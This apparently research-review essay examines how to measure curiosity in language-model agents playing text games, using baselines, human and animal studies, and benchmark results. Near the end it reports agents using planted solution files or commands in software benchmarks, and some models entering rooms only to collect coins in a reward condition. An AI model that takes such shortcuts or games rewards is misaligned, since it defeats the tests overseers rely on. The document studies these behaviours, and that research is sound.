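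Longer games give the same impression. The generated games of Zhang and colleagues set the player a series of quests, and the agent's prompt contains no instruction to explore. In *Remnant*, which has 18 areas, GPT-5 explored four areas and completed three quest stages in 500 steps when it could see its whole history. When it could see only the last 20 steps, it explored seven areas but completed one stage. In *Mark*, GPT-5 finished all 17 stages and explored ten areas with its whole history, and finished 11 stages and explored 13 areas with a more limited memory. The limited-memory run was also longer, 500 steps against 192, which probably accounts for some of the extra areas. These are single runs, but in both games the run with the higher score explored fewer areas.

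Zhang and colleagues also noticed that agents often declined to pick up objects unrelated to the current quest. Even with its whole history, GPT-5 collected only 18 of the 83 types of object in *Remnant*. This comes closer to measuring unprompted inclination than anything in Ye and colleagues' experiment, and the agents' behaviour doesn't look much like curiosity. But some of the ignored objects were ingredients the agents would need later, so poor planning may partly explain it.

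Cui and colleagues report newer models' scores on Jericho's human-written games. GPT-6 Astra earned 24.9% of the available points in 100 steps and 66.9% in 500, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned 20.0% and 57.0%. Some of these points came from memory. At the start of *Zork*, Astra's reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough", and a player who follows a walkthrough can earn full marks without exploring.

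For slightly older models, Cui and colleagues do report one measure that is closer to exploration, the share of observations in the last quarter of a run that were new. It was 52.8% for five models that reason before acting, including Claude Opus 4.6, and 37.9% for five that don't. Stronger models therefore seem to keep reaching new situations for longer, although all of them were playing for points.

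Progress measures have the same limitation as scores if they are based only on the steps needed to finish a game. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 25 classic games that measures progress by the checkpoints a player must pass to finish, so reading every optional letter would not raise an agent's progress.

### A hub with eight side rooms

A reference policy is a simple player whose rates are used for comparison. Suppose a hall opens onto eight side rooms, none of which has another exit. The player starts in the hall, and each move takes it into a side room or back to the hall.

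A systematic searcher never goes out to the same room twice. It makes eight trips out and seven back, so it sees every room in 15 moves.

A random walker picks one of the eight doors at random each time it stands in the hall. If it has already seen k rooms, the chance that the next door leads to a new one is (8 − k)/8, so finding the next new room takes 8/(8 − k) trips on average. Adding these up gives the expected number of trips:

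8 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 21.7

Each trip takes two moves, except the last, which needs no return. The random walker therefore needs about 42.5 moves on average to see all eight rooms, nearly three times as many as the systematic searcher.

The difference is much smaller if both players stop after 15 moves. By then the random walker has made eight trips, and its chance of having missed any particular room is (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34. On average it has seen 66% of the rooms, about 5.3 of the 8, so an agent with the same coverage after 15 moves has matched chance.

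The step budget also affects the comparison. After 100 moves, the random walker has seen 7.99 rooms on average. Almost any agent that keeps moving would then score close to 100%, so coverage would not show how it chose its doors.

The chance level also depends on the map. If the eight rooms lie in a line beyond the starting room, a systematic searcher reaches the end in eight moves, while a random walker takes an average of 64 because it keeps turning back. In its first eight moves, the random walker sees an average of 3.1 of the 8 rooms, or 39%.

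Real games vary even more. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* reports that in 500 interactions, a random player reached 89% of the target states in quests with three stages, about as many as the best language models. On the two harder sets of quests, the random player reached 22% and 4%.

### Choosing the reference players

A random baseline for a text game has to specify which commands the player chooses from. A player that chooses only among the exits is harder to beat than one that chooses among all possible commands, as the random agent of Zhang and colleagues does. If a player in the hub tossed a coin before each command to decide whether to move or examine something, it would need about 85 commands to see all eight rooms, because half its commands would leave it where it was.

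The rule for counting steps also has to be the same for every player. Hausknecht and colleagues ended an episode after 100 valid steps. They didn't count invalid commands because an agent that often produced them would otherwise hardly get past the start.

A systematic searcher keeps a record of where it has been and what it has tried. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes one for visual puzzle games that builds a graph of the states it has seen and the actions that connect them, then heads for states with untried actions. A text-game version could do the same with rooms and exits. Because such a program is designed to be thorough, matching it shows that an agent is thorough, which is weaker evidence of curiosity than matching a curious person would be.

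The goal-only player is the most relevant comparison for measuring curiosity, because it shows how much exploration the task itself requires. Suppose the goal is to find a key in one of the hub's eight side rooms. A player who knows the key's location visits one room. A player who doesn't know it, and searches systematically until finding the key, visits 4.5 rooms on average, which is 56% coverage from pursuing the goal alone. The number of rooms an agent visits after finding the key is therefore more informative about its curiosity than the total number it visits.

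In a published game, a walkthrough can serve as the informed goal-only player. Cui and colleagues use walkthroughs this way for scores, and report that the walkthroughs earn 58.2% of Jericho's points in 100 steps and 95.8% in 500. Replaying the same commands while counting rooms would show how much of each map a player must see to win.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a set of visual games without instructions, compares the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game with the best results of people playing it for the first time. The difference estimates how many actions even efficient newcomers use to find out how the game works. An agent that uses fewer may already know something about the game, while one that uses many more may be curious, confused or slow.

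### How much people explore

Human players are a useful comparison because they rarely see everything. *DATA Agent* (2018) reports an experiment with two generated detective games, in which players travelled between cities and questioned characters to find a culprit. In 73% of the plays of one game and 63% of the other, the player had fewer conversations than there were characters, and so missed some of them. In one of the games, players had from 3 to 15 conversations, and both players who had only three still won. A range this wide is more informative than an average. It would also be odd to call an agent incurious for missing some characters when most human players did too.

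People told simply to explore don't reach full coverage either. In *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality*, 27 people walked freely around a virtual city for 30 minutes and saw 83% of its houses on average. That figure can't be used directly as a target for a text game, because a person looking down a street may see several houses at once, while a text-game player usually enters one room at a time.

Three other studies tested people and language models on the same game. Zhang and colleagues had one person play each of two games for up to 500 steps. In *Remnant*, the person explored ten areas and GPT-5 explored four. In *Mark*, both explored ten. Because each game had only one tester, these results show what a person can do but don't measure how much people vary.

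*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares people and models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game where players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. The 29,493 people found 42 elements on average within 500 trials. Among models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B found 9, GPT-4o found 35 and o1 found 177. However, the models had 500 trials each, while 90% of the people stopped sooner and the average person played about 159. With 500 trials each, people would probably have beaten GPT-4o by more and trailed o1 by less.

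Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *DiG-bench* by giving people and models the same 70 text-only games with hidden rules and hidden goals. On the levels that both completed, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 46, with wide variation in both groups. These averages may hide a difference, however, because they leave out the levels that either side failed, where long, fruitless searches are most likely.

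Many of these games include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their ordinary steps. When Battleday and colleagues told Gemini the rules, it almost stopped using the sandbox, and it won 69 games, up from 18. It seems to have been experimenting earlier to learn the rules. An agent that explores only to win would behave this way, but a curious agent might also stop experimenting once it knew the rules.

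For ordinary text adventures, the most promising human data may be transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play them. *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) describes 426 transcripts covering more than 500 games, by experienced players who may not know the particular game. A researcher could replay their commands and count rooms and inspections. The original transcripts would be better for this than the cleaned ones, which omit unrecognised commands and the commands for saving and loading. Without a load command, a replay could leave the player in the wrong room. The players also discuss what to do, so the results would describe how a group explores rather than how an individual does.

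### Stating a rate relative to its references

No single percentage separates an exploratory agent from an unexploratory one. Chance alone gives 66% in the hub, 39% in the line of rooms, and anything from 36% to 54% on the three grid maps. A useful way to compare results is to place the agent on a scale between the random walker and the systematic searcher:

relative coverage = (agent − random walker) ÷ (systematic searcher − random walker)

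All three players must have the same step limit. A score of 0 means the agent explores at chance level, and a score of 1 means it explores as thoroughly as the searcher. An agent that sees seven of the hub's rooms in 15 moves scores (7 − 5.25)/(8 − 5.25), or 0.64.

Relative coverage can rank two results differently from raw coverage. Sandfuchs and colleagues didn't run a systematic searcher, but full coverage can stand in for its score, because GPT-5 reached it on every map when the prompt included examples. Qwen3-235B uncovered 52.7% of the easy map, for a relative coverage of −0.02. DeepSeek-R1 uncovered only 43.0% of the hard map, but its relative coverage is higher, at 0.11. GPT-5 uncovered 89.2% of the hard map, for a relative coverage of 0.83.

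Scoring agents against people needs care because some human-relative measures penalise exploration. *Schema* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score, which falls steeply when an agent takes more actions than the human baseline. This makes sense as a test of efficient learning, but an agent that inspected everything in a level before finishing it would score badly.

The number of rooms a random walker sees also varies from run to run. In the hub, it sees six or more rooms in 15 moves about 39% of the time, so a single run with six rooms doesn't show that an agent explores more than chance. It sees at least seven about 7% of the time, and all eight about once in 416 runs. Repeating the game makes modest differences meaningful, because ten random walkers would average at least six rooms less than 1% of the time.

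A complete statement about the hub might read: "Over ten runs of 15 moves, the agent saw 7 of the 8 side rooms on average. A random walker sees 5.3, a systematic searcher sees 8, and a player who stops on finding the key sees 4.5." If people have played the same game for the first time, the report should also include their median and range. It should give the raw counts even when it includes the relative score, because the formula becomes unstable when the random walker and systematic searcher see nearly the same number of rooms. After 100 moves in the hub, they differ by about a hundredth of a room, and an agent that missed one room would score about −98.

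## Choices that pay nothing: optional information and new versus familiar rooms

An agent that sees seven of the hub's eight side rooms may have been looking for the key the whole time rather than exploring out of curiosity. A researcher can rule out that explanation by offering a choice in which looking brings no reward, or carries a penalty, and counting how often the agent still looks.

Suppose an agent always picks the option it values more. Reading a letter is worth T(read) to its task, and skipping the letter is worth T(skip). Reading also has some further value, I, which may come from the information. The agent reads if

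T(read) + I > T(skip)

A coverage rate reflects the whole left-hand side, so a high rate could come from task value alone. If the letter is useless and reading it carries no penalty, the two T terms are equal, and the agent reads only if I is above zero. If reading it deducts c points, the agent reads only if I is greater than c, so the largest deduction it accepts is an estimate of I.

Real agents are less consistent than this. An agent that answers at random will read half the letters at any price, so it helps to look for a reading rate above one half when reading is free and a decline as the price rises. The term I also covers everything apart from task value, including a habit of reading letters or a tendency to choose the first option on a list.

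### What people and animals pay to know

Lotteries make it easy to offer useless information, because knowing the result early doesn't change it. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave people an even chance of winning 20 cents in each round. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over. In one set, a black majority meant a win and a red majority meant a loss, while in the other the colours meant nothing. People paid 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents for the informative set, but only if they won.

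Averaged over all four prices, the 40 participants chose the informative cards 43.95% of the time. They chose them well over half the time when the information was free, and less often as the price rose. On average they gave up 2.87% of the available winnings. Someone who always paid the top price, 5 cents on a win, would lose a quarter of their expected winnings.

A few cents may still be too little to care about. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) used pain instead, applying a heated probe to the forearm and calibrating the heat for each of 40 people. Participants who accepted the heat learned how much a coin flip had won them. Those who refused never found out, but still received the money. Participants accepted even the highest of three pain levels, at an average of 45.8°C, in nearly half of the trials. Refusing saved no time, because the program paused for five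 seconds either way.

Trivia questions come closer to a letter in a game, since the answer has nothing to do with winnings. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, by Kang, Hsu and colleagues, ten students each had 25 tokens for 50 questions and could spend one token to see an answer. The tokens had no cash value, but spending one meant giving up another answer. Another twenty students instead had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for an answer, and could skip to the next question if they lost patience.

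Students were more likely to spend tokens or time on answers they had rated themselves more curious about, and the pattern was significant for 28 of the 30 students individually. Those who spent time waited 3.7 seconds longer for each standard deviation increase in rated curiosity. Without the ratings, their spending would be harder to interpret, because a student might simply have used all the tokens at the start.

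*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes a trivia experiment in which people had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see an answer. The expected effort made no difference to their curiosity. An agent that declines to read a letter when reading it takes a lot of effort may therefore be as curious about the contents as an agent that reads one when it takes little.

In the largest of these experiments, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024, *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*) had 565 people choose between pairs of lotteries, some of which came with early news of the result. People chose the lottery with news 69% of the time and valued the news at 1 cent on average, or 17% of a typical lottery's expected payout. Monkeys doing a similar task for juice behaved much the same way, and one gave up 16% of its expected juice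 for the news.

People paid an average of 1.06 cents for news when the result was uncertain, and still paid 0.72 cents, about two-thirds as much, when it was certain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted visible confirmation that the money was coming. Whatever the reason, the difference of 0.34 cents is a better estimate of what people paid to resolve uncertainty than the full 1.06 cents.

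Some other animals also give up rewards for information. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes pigeons that preferred an option averaging two food pellets, with a signal of how many were coming, to a guaranteed three pellets. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review this research in *To know or not to know?* and report that pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields five times less reward. Rats also prefer early information, but not when they must give up a lot of reward to get it, and goldfish showed no preference for it.

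Ajuwon and colleagues consider several explanations besides curiosity. A signal that often comes before food may become attractive in itself, or an animal may enjoy anticipating a reward. Knowing what is coming could also let it prepare, for example by moving to the feeder early. Pigeons seem to lose interest when the signal can only predict a bad outcome, which is odd if they want to reduce uncertainty.

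Another explanation is that early news is nearly always useful in the wild, so starlings still apply their foraging rule in the laboratory and choose signals that are useless there. Similarly, reading usually helps in adventure games, so a model that has learned from game transcripts might read a letter even when it is useless.

### Four choices for a text game

#### A letter worth no points

The simplest version puts a sealed letter in a room that the agent has to cross anyway. The letter contains no clue, opening it earns no points, and the agent has enough steps to open it without lowering its score.

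The agent has to know all this, and telling it may not be enough. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had the same worry about their human participants, so they used a questionnaire afterwards to check what the participants had understood. A researcher can check a language model's understanding better by copying the run at the moment of choice and asking the copy whether reading the letter would affect its score. The original run continues without the question in its context.

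People paid for news of a result that was already certain, so the game could include a second kind of letter, one that the agent has already read in full. If the agent opens both kinds equally often, it is probably opening letters out of habit. New information might explain only the difference between the two rates.

#### A side room with a price

Suppose the agent earns 20 coins for delivering a parcel, and its instructions say that its final score is the number of coins it has left. On the way it passes a room with a painting in it, and the doorkeeper charges 0, 1, 3 or 5 coins. Three invented agents might enter at these rates:

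| Invented agent | Free | 1 coin | 3 coins | 5 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plays only for coins | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also values seeing the room | 95% | 70% | 35% | 15% |

The random agent enters more often than the third agent at the two highest prices, so testing at only one price could be very misleading. The coin-seeker's 50% entry rate for a free room is arbitrary, because entering doesn't change its score and some other habit will determine whether it goes in.

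A step budget can penalise detours if steps are scarce. When a task takes 20 commands and the budget is 30, an agent can make a three-command detour and still finish. With a budget of 22, the same detour makes the agent fail the task. Deducting one point per command gives a penalty between these extremes.

#### Time left after the goal

It is much easier to believe that the letter is useless if the agent can keep playing after it delivers the parcel, and the game announces that the task is complete and the score can no longer change.

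Many scaffolds require a command on every turn, so an agent with nothing to do may examine the furniture only because it has to enter something. The game should therefore accept "wait" and "stop" as ordinary commands, and the prompt should list them. Bode and colleagues' five-second pause similarly prevented people from refusing the heat just to finish sooner. With these commands available, the useful count is the number of leftover commands that reveal something new before the agent stops or settles into waiting.

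The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often ignored objects unrelated to their quests. Giving them leftover time would also show whether they would examine those objects once they had nothing else to do.

#### Two doors

Novelty preference has a standard test in rats, which *Hippocampal Acetylcholine Depletion Has No Effect on Anxiety, Spatial Novelty Preference* describes. A rat explores a Y-shaped maze for five minutes while a block closes one of the three arms. It spends a minute in its cage, and then returns to the maze with every arm open. There is no food in any arm. *Affective phenotypes in heterozygous LRRK2 R1441G knock-in mice* (2025) uses a similar maze and turns the time spent in the new arm (N) and the familiar arm (F) into an index:

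(N − F) ÷ (N + F)

The index is 0 for an animal that divides its time equally and 1 for one that stays entirely in the new arm.

In a text version, the agent starts in a hall with a pantry to the west and a locked door to the east. It looks around the pantry and comes back. The game then displays a message that both doors are open and that the agent may go through only one. The message mentions both doors because mentioning only the east door would draw attention to the new room. The agent is limited to one door because it could otherwise see both rooms without choosing between them. Each run gives one choice, so N and F become numbers of runs. If the agent takes the new door in 26 of 40 runs, the index is (26 − 14)/40, or 0.30. An agent choosing at random would take the new door in 26 or more of the 40 runs about 4% of the time.

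Unlike the pantry, the new room is unfamiliar and the agent doesn't know what it contains. A sign on the door describing the room in full would remove most of that uncertainty, and a sealed box in the pantry would give the agent something to find out there. An agent that then ignores the new room and goes back for the box is choosing information over novelty, much like the children who stayed with the red box.

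### Door order, names and contents

A preference for new rooms can easily be a preference for something else that happens to go with them. The order in which the game lists the exits is an obvious candidate. Three more invented agents show what happens when a researcher lists the new door first in half of the runs:

| Invented agent | New door listed first | New door listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
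| Always takes the first door | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers new rooms | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Prefers new rooms and leans towards the first door | 90% | 50% | 70% |

If the new door had always come first, the agent that always takes the first door would have seemed the most exploratory of the three. The average removes this bias from door order, and the difference between the two columns measures it.

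The new room should also be to the east in half of the runs and to the west in the other half, because many of the models that Sandfuchs and colleagues tested favoured moving up and right. Bennett and colleagues varied which key selected the informative cards and whether those cards were labelled A or B, and found that neither had a significant effect on choices. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues marked the informative lotteries with a colour chosen at random for each person, and swapped the colours halfway through.

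Room names matter more in a text game than colours do on a screen, because a door marked "vault" suggests treasure more than one marked "broom cupboard", whatever lies behind them. Plain names such as "the grey room" and "the brown room" are less likely to bias the agent's choice, and they should be swapped between the two rooms from run to run.

Contents are the hardest to control because a model may prefer some subjects to others. An agent that reads an optional letter about astronomy may be curious about its contents or may just favour text about astronomy. Putting the same letters in the new room for half of the runs and in the familiar room for the other half separates these explanations. Two directions, two listing orders, two sets of names and two sets of contents give 16 versions of the two-door game, and a program can generate them all.

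The toll for each piece of information should also be assigned at random. In the trivia experiment with key presses, the researchers randomly chose whether each question required 15 or 60 presses for each participant, so no question always required more. A text game that always put the dullest letter behind the highest toll would make the agent look more sensitive to tolls than it is.

### Four rooms of letters

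Tagliabue and Dung (2025) put several of these ideas into practice in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* to find out whether language models act on the preferences they state, as a step towards measuring AI welfare. Their environment had a hallway and four rooms, each with 20 letters. At each turn the agent could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. In the prompt, they told the model only that it was "an AI agent reading letters".

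The researchers had first asked each model 300 times, in three different wordings, what it would like to talk about. One room held letters on the topics that came up most often. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks such as listing facts, and criticism of the model. For each session, the researchers shuffled the themes among the rooms and the letters within each room.

They tested three models from 2025, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, running ten sessions per model in each of three conditions, 90 in total. In the free condition, the agents could read whatever they liked. The other two conditions started the same way but added coins once the agent had read four letters. In the cost condition, the agent received 200 coins and paid to enter each room: 20 for the favourite theme, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition,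 it started with no coins and earned them by entering rooms, on a reversed scale that paid 2 for the favourite theme and 20 for criticism.

| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters read on the favourite theme, free | 4.6 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Letters read on each other theme, free | 2.0 to 2.1 | 2.2 to 3.1 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Favourite theme's share of reading, free | 42.0% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
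| The same share with costs | 36.4% | 27.7% | 27% |
| The same share with rewards | 32.7% | 24.9% | 19% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favoured the topics they had named. Sonnet 4 went first to the room for its topic in all ten free sessions, and Opus 4 did so in nine.

#### A preference for content

None of this is a preference for novelty, because every room was familiar by the time the agent could choose. Each session began with a tour in which the agent visited all four rooms, saw the first 25 words of each letter and wrote a short description of each room. These descriptions stayed in its context from then on.

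Repeatedly returning to a favourite room is the opposite of preferring novelty. In one free session, Sonnet 4 read all 20 letters in its favourite room and only six in the other three combined. Each letter was still partly unread, so the agent was getting new text, but of the kind it had already seen most. It may have been curious about one narrow subject, and on Loewenstein's account a 25-word preview should create an information gap. But the agent also replied automatically to every letter it read, so it may have preferred writing about consciousness to writing code, without particularly wanting to know how the letters ended.

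Sonnet 3.7's 26% is almost exactly what random reading would produce, but its choices don't look random. It read at least two letters from each room in every free session, and exactly two from each in all four sessions where it read eight letters. Random picks would split eight letters evenly only about 4% of the time. Sonnet 3.7 seems to have sampled the rooms systematically, a form of exploration that a preference score can't measure.

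Coverage was low throughout. In the free condition, the models read an average of 10.7, 17.4 and 10.2 of the 80 letters, in the order of the table. This was partly because sessions lasted only 20 minutes for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and 10 minutes for Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 spent much of its time waiting and writing reflections. In nearly all test runs, Sonnet 3.7 stopped exploring after five to seven minutes, claiming that it had answered all the letters.

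Tagliabue and Dung tried to fix this by telling Sonnet 3.7 how many letters there were. When the prompt reported how many of a room's 20 letters the model had read, the model finished each room before moving on. When the prompt mentioned that the environment contained 80 letters in total, the model explored more but treated the number as an instruction to read all 80. The researchers discarded both versions. The model had treated seemingly neutral information as a task, so its extra reading didn't show what it would choose for itself.

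#### What the coins were worth

Under the cost condition, Opus 4 still read more letters on its favourite theme than on any other, averaging 6.0. It read 4.4 letters of criticism according to the session records, although the paper's summary gives 4.0. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share for the expensive room suggests a strong preference, because one might expect an agent to avoid a room almost entirely when it costs ten times as much.

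This argument depends on the coins being worth something. As Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge, nobody told the agents what the coins were for. Unspent coins also bought nothing. In the eight cost sessions on record, Opus 4 finished with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins. Kang and colleagues' tokens had no cash value either, but each one bought an answer and there weren't enough to buy every answer.

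The 20-coin price also covered entry to the room, so an agent could pay once and read every letter inside, although Sonnet 4 misinterpreted this rule. Opus 4 read more letters on average when entry cost coins (16.6) than when it was free (10.7).

Paying agents on entry was a bigger problem in the reward condition, where they could collect coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 1,150 coins per session, which takes at least 57 visits at no more than 20 coins each, but it read fewer than 12 letters. Sonnet 4 also read more criticism than anything else once criticism paid best. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite theme (3.6) than letters of criticism (3.3), but it too sometimes went in and out of rooms for the coins.

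Small changes would make this a test of curiosity. The tour could leave out one randomly chosen room, and the researchers could charge for each letter in coins that count towards a final score. Letters that need no reply would help separate reading from writing.

### Choosing the unknown or choosing what opens more options

When a game has dozens of possible actions, offering the agent one choice at a time is not always practical. A researcher can instead record everything the agent chose and use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributed to those choices. Pan and colleagues did this with *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements, starting with water, fire, earth and air. All ten combinations of these four produce something, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs among the game's 720 elements do.

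The analysis separates two reasons for picking an element. One is uncertainty, which is high for elements that the player has rarely used:

U = √(log T ÷ (t + 1))

T is the number of trials so far, and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. After 100 trials, with natural logarithms, an element the player has never chosen scores 2.15 and one chosen nine times scores 0.68.

The other reason is empowerment, which is high for elements likely to lead to many further combinations. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. For a pair of elements, empowerment is the probability that the pair combines, multiplied by the average empowerment of the likely results. A pair with an even chance of producing an element with an empowerment of 10 therefore scores 5. The estimates came from a neural network built for an earlier study of human players, and Pan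 and colleagues adjusted them as each game went on.

The regression then used an element's uncertainty, its empowerment and the trial number to predict whether a player would choose it. People gave weight to both uncertainty and empowerment. GPT-4o and the two Llama models gave almost none to empowerment, while o1 gave it more than people did. This fits the number of discoveries each made, with people between GPT-4o and o1. DeepSeek-R1, which like o1 reasons at length before answering, came close to the human average. Combining little-used elements works well at first, but as a player's collection grows, most untried pairs fail.

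Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, increased the weight on uncertainty but had no clear effect on empowerment. Part of that increase may reflect less repetition, because the larger models also repeated fewer failed combinations at higher temperatures. Giving GPT-4o explicit hints about strategy raised its average from 35 elements to 43, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

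Pan and colleagues argue that the weaker models "think too fast". A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found the strongest trace of the eventual choice in layer 1 and of uncertainty in layer 2, but the strongest trace of empowerment only in layer 72. They conclude that the model may choose an element before it has computed where that element could lead.

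The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A trace of the choice in an early layer doesn't show that the choice is final, since later layers can still change the output. When the researchers switched off the feature most closely related to empowerment, the model's small weight on empowerment fell further, so the information in later layers must have had some influence. The published conference version (Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adds that GPT-4o's written reasoning was brief, while DeepSeek's went repeatedly over past trials and possible combinations.

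The same method would work on a text-game log. For every object within reach, a researcher could record how often the agent has used it, how many new options it is likely to open up, and whether it is relevant to the task. A key or a ladder would score high on empowerment, while an unread diary would score close to zero. An agent that picks the diary anyway is not just trying to increase its options.

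Pan and colleagues' formula for uncertainty would need to change, however. It counts past uses, so a blank sheet of paper that the agent has never touched scores as high as an unread diary. The formula is therefore closer to a measure of novelty than of how much there is to learn. The players of *Little Alchemy 2* had also been told to find new elements, so both weights describe how they explored when exploring was the task. Fitting the regression only to commands the agent issues after completing the goal would come closer to measuring curiosity.

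## Whether the agent investigates something it did not expect

An optional letter or a second door offers the agent a choice. An agent can also show curiosity without being offered one, for example by stopping on its way across a room because the clock on the wall is running backwards. To test for this, a researcher puts something odd in the agent's path and records discovery and interaction. Discovery means that the oddity appeared in the text the agent received, and interaction means that the agent then did something about it. The most useful figure is the interaction rate among runs that included a discovery, because an agent that never entered the room had no chance to be curious about the clock.

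### A labelled solution in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in software tasks, where an agent types commands and reads replies much as it does in a text game. They put the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, where the agent repairs faults in real programs, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working folder. In AppWorld, where the agent manages simulated email, shopping and payment accounts, it was an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

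Each agent made ten attempts at each task. If c of the n attempts at a task included an interaction, the chance of finding at least one interaction among k attempts drawn from them is

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The published rate is the average over all tasks, and discovery@k uses the same formula with discoveries in place of interactions. When k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n. An agent that opened the file in 3 of 10 attempts scores 0.30 at k = 1 but 1 − 21/252, or 0.92, at k = 5, so an agent that doesn't open the file in most attempts can still score high when k is large.

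The table gives the rates at k = 1. The last column is the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate. Command A is a model from Cohere, which the researchers had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction given discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
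| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

The AppWorld agents almost always read about the command but almost never called it. The Terminal-Bench results varied by model. Engländer and colleagues write that even well-configured agents ignore discovered solutions in most runs. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, but the other two models acted on nearly two-thirds of the solutions they found.

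How often an agent interacted with the solution also varied by task. If gpt-oss-120b had been equally likely (37.1%) to interact with the solution on every Terminal-Bench task, it would have done so at least once in ten attempts on about 99% of them. It did so on 82.5%, and never interacted with the solution on the remaining 14 tasks.

The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, agents interacted slightly less often with a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md (7.0%) than with one called SOLUTION.sh (8.4%). The detection method is fairly crude because it counts an interaction whenever a command contains the name of the file or the solution command. Deleting the file would therefore count, but printing every file in the folder with a wildcard would not.

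Agents also pass over evidence that researchers did not plant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines runs in which something went wrong. In 68 of them, the agent had received evidence against its mistaken belief or action before the problem became visible, but it acted on that evidence in only 7. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that many agents overlook unexpected changes in their environment.

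### What raises and lowers the rate

The model gpt-oss-120b has three settings for how long it reasons before acting. On Terminal-Bench, interaction given discovery rose from 17.7% at the lowest setting to 36.7% at the middle one and 45.7% at the highest, but on AppWorld the interaction rate stayed at or below 0.5% at every setting. Making the model's output more random had no noticeable effect.

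The prompt matters more for interpreting the results, because the 37.1% for gpt-oss-120b came from a prompt that ordered the agent to investigate every file it discovered. With no instruction to explore, the rate was 23.1%. An instruction to explore first raised it to 29.3%, and adding "Be curious", with advice not to assume the given approach was best, raised it only to 30.1%. The 23.1% is therefore the best estimate of how often the agent investigates without being told to, and the 37.1% partly measures obedience. The agent still disobeyed the order in more than half of the runs in which it saw the file.

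Engländer and colleagues found that agents on SWE-Bench interacted with the solution less often when they had a dedicated file-editing tool. They tested two models in two scaffolds, and the tool reduced interaction in all four combinations, roughly halving it in one scaffold with a smaller drop in the other. Agents that did open the solution did so at about the same point, at a median of step 18 with the tool and step 15 without it, so the tool seems to stop some agents from looking at all.

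The researchers compared versions of Command A trained on different sets of successful runs. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld's own narrow range of tasks interacted with the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on a broader range. The narrowly trained version solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but slightly fewer when it had ten attempts. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on similar software tasks interacted with the solution more often than the broadly trained one (21.5% against 14.8%), so training on similar tasks doesn't always reduce interaction.

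These comparisons are between two trained models, so they don't show that training reduced a tendency Command A already had. Training may also have discouraged looking around, because the researchers kept only the shortest successful run for each task.

They then tried to train the behaviour in, using three methods:

- selecting training runs in which the agent's first turns showed curiosity
- removing files partway through a run and later putting them back, so that the environment changed unexpectedly
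- inserting disruptive turns that the agent had to recover from, without training it to produce those turns itself

None of the three led to higher interaction rates. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn from ordinary training runs to look for what they already expect, because the replies they get in those runs nearly always fit their plans.

### Why an agent might leave the solution alone

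An agent that ignores solution.sh may not have noticed it. It may also distrust the file or think that using it would be cheating, and neither would show a lack of curiosity.

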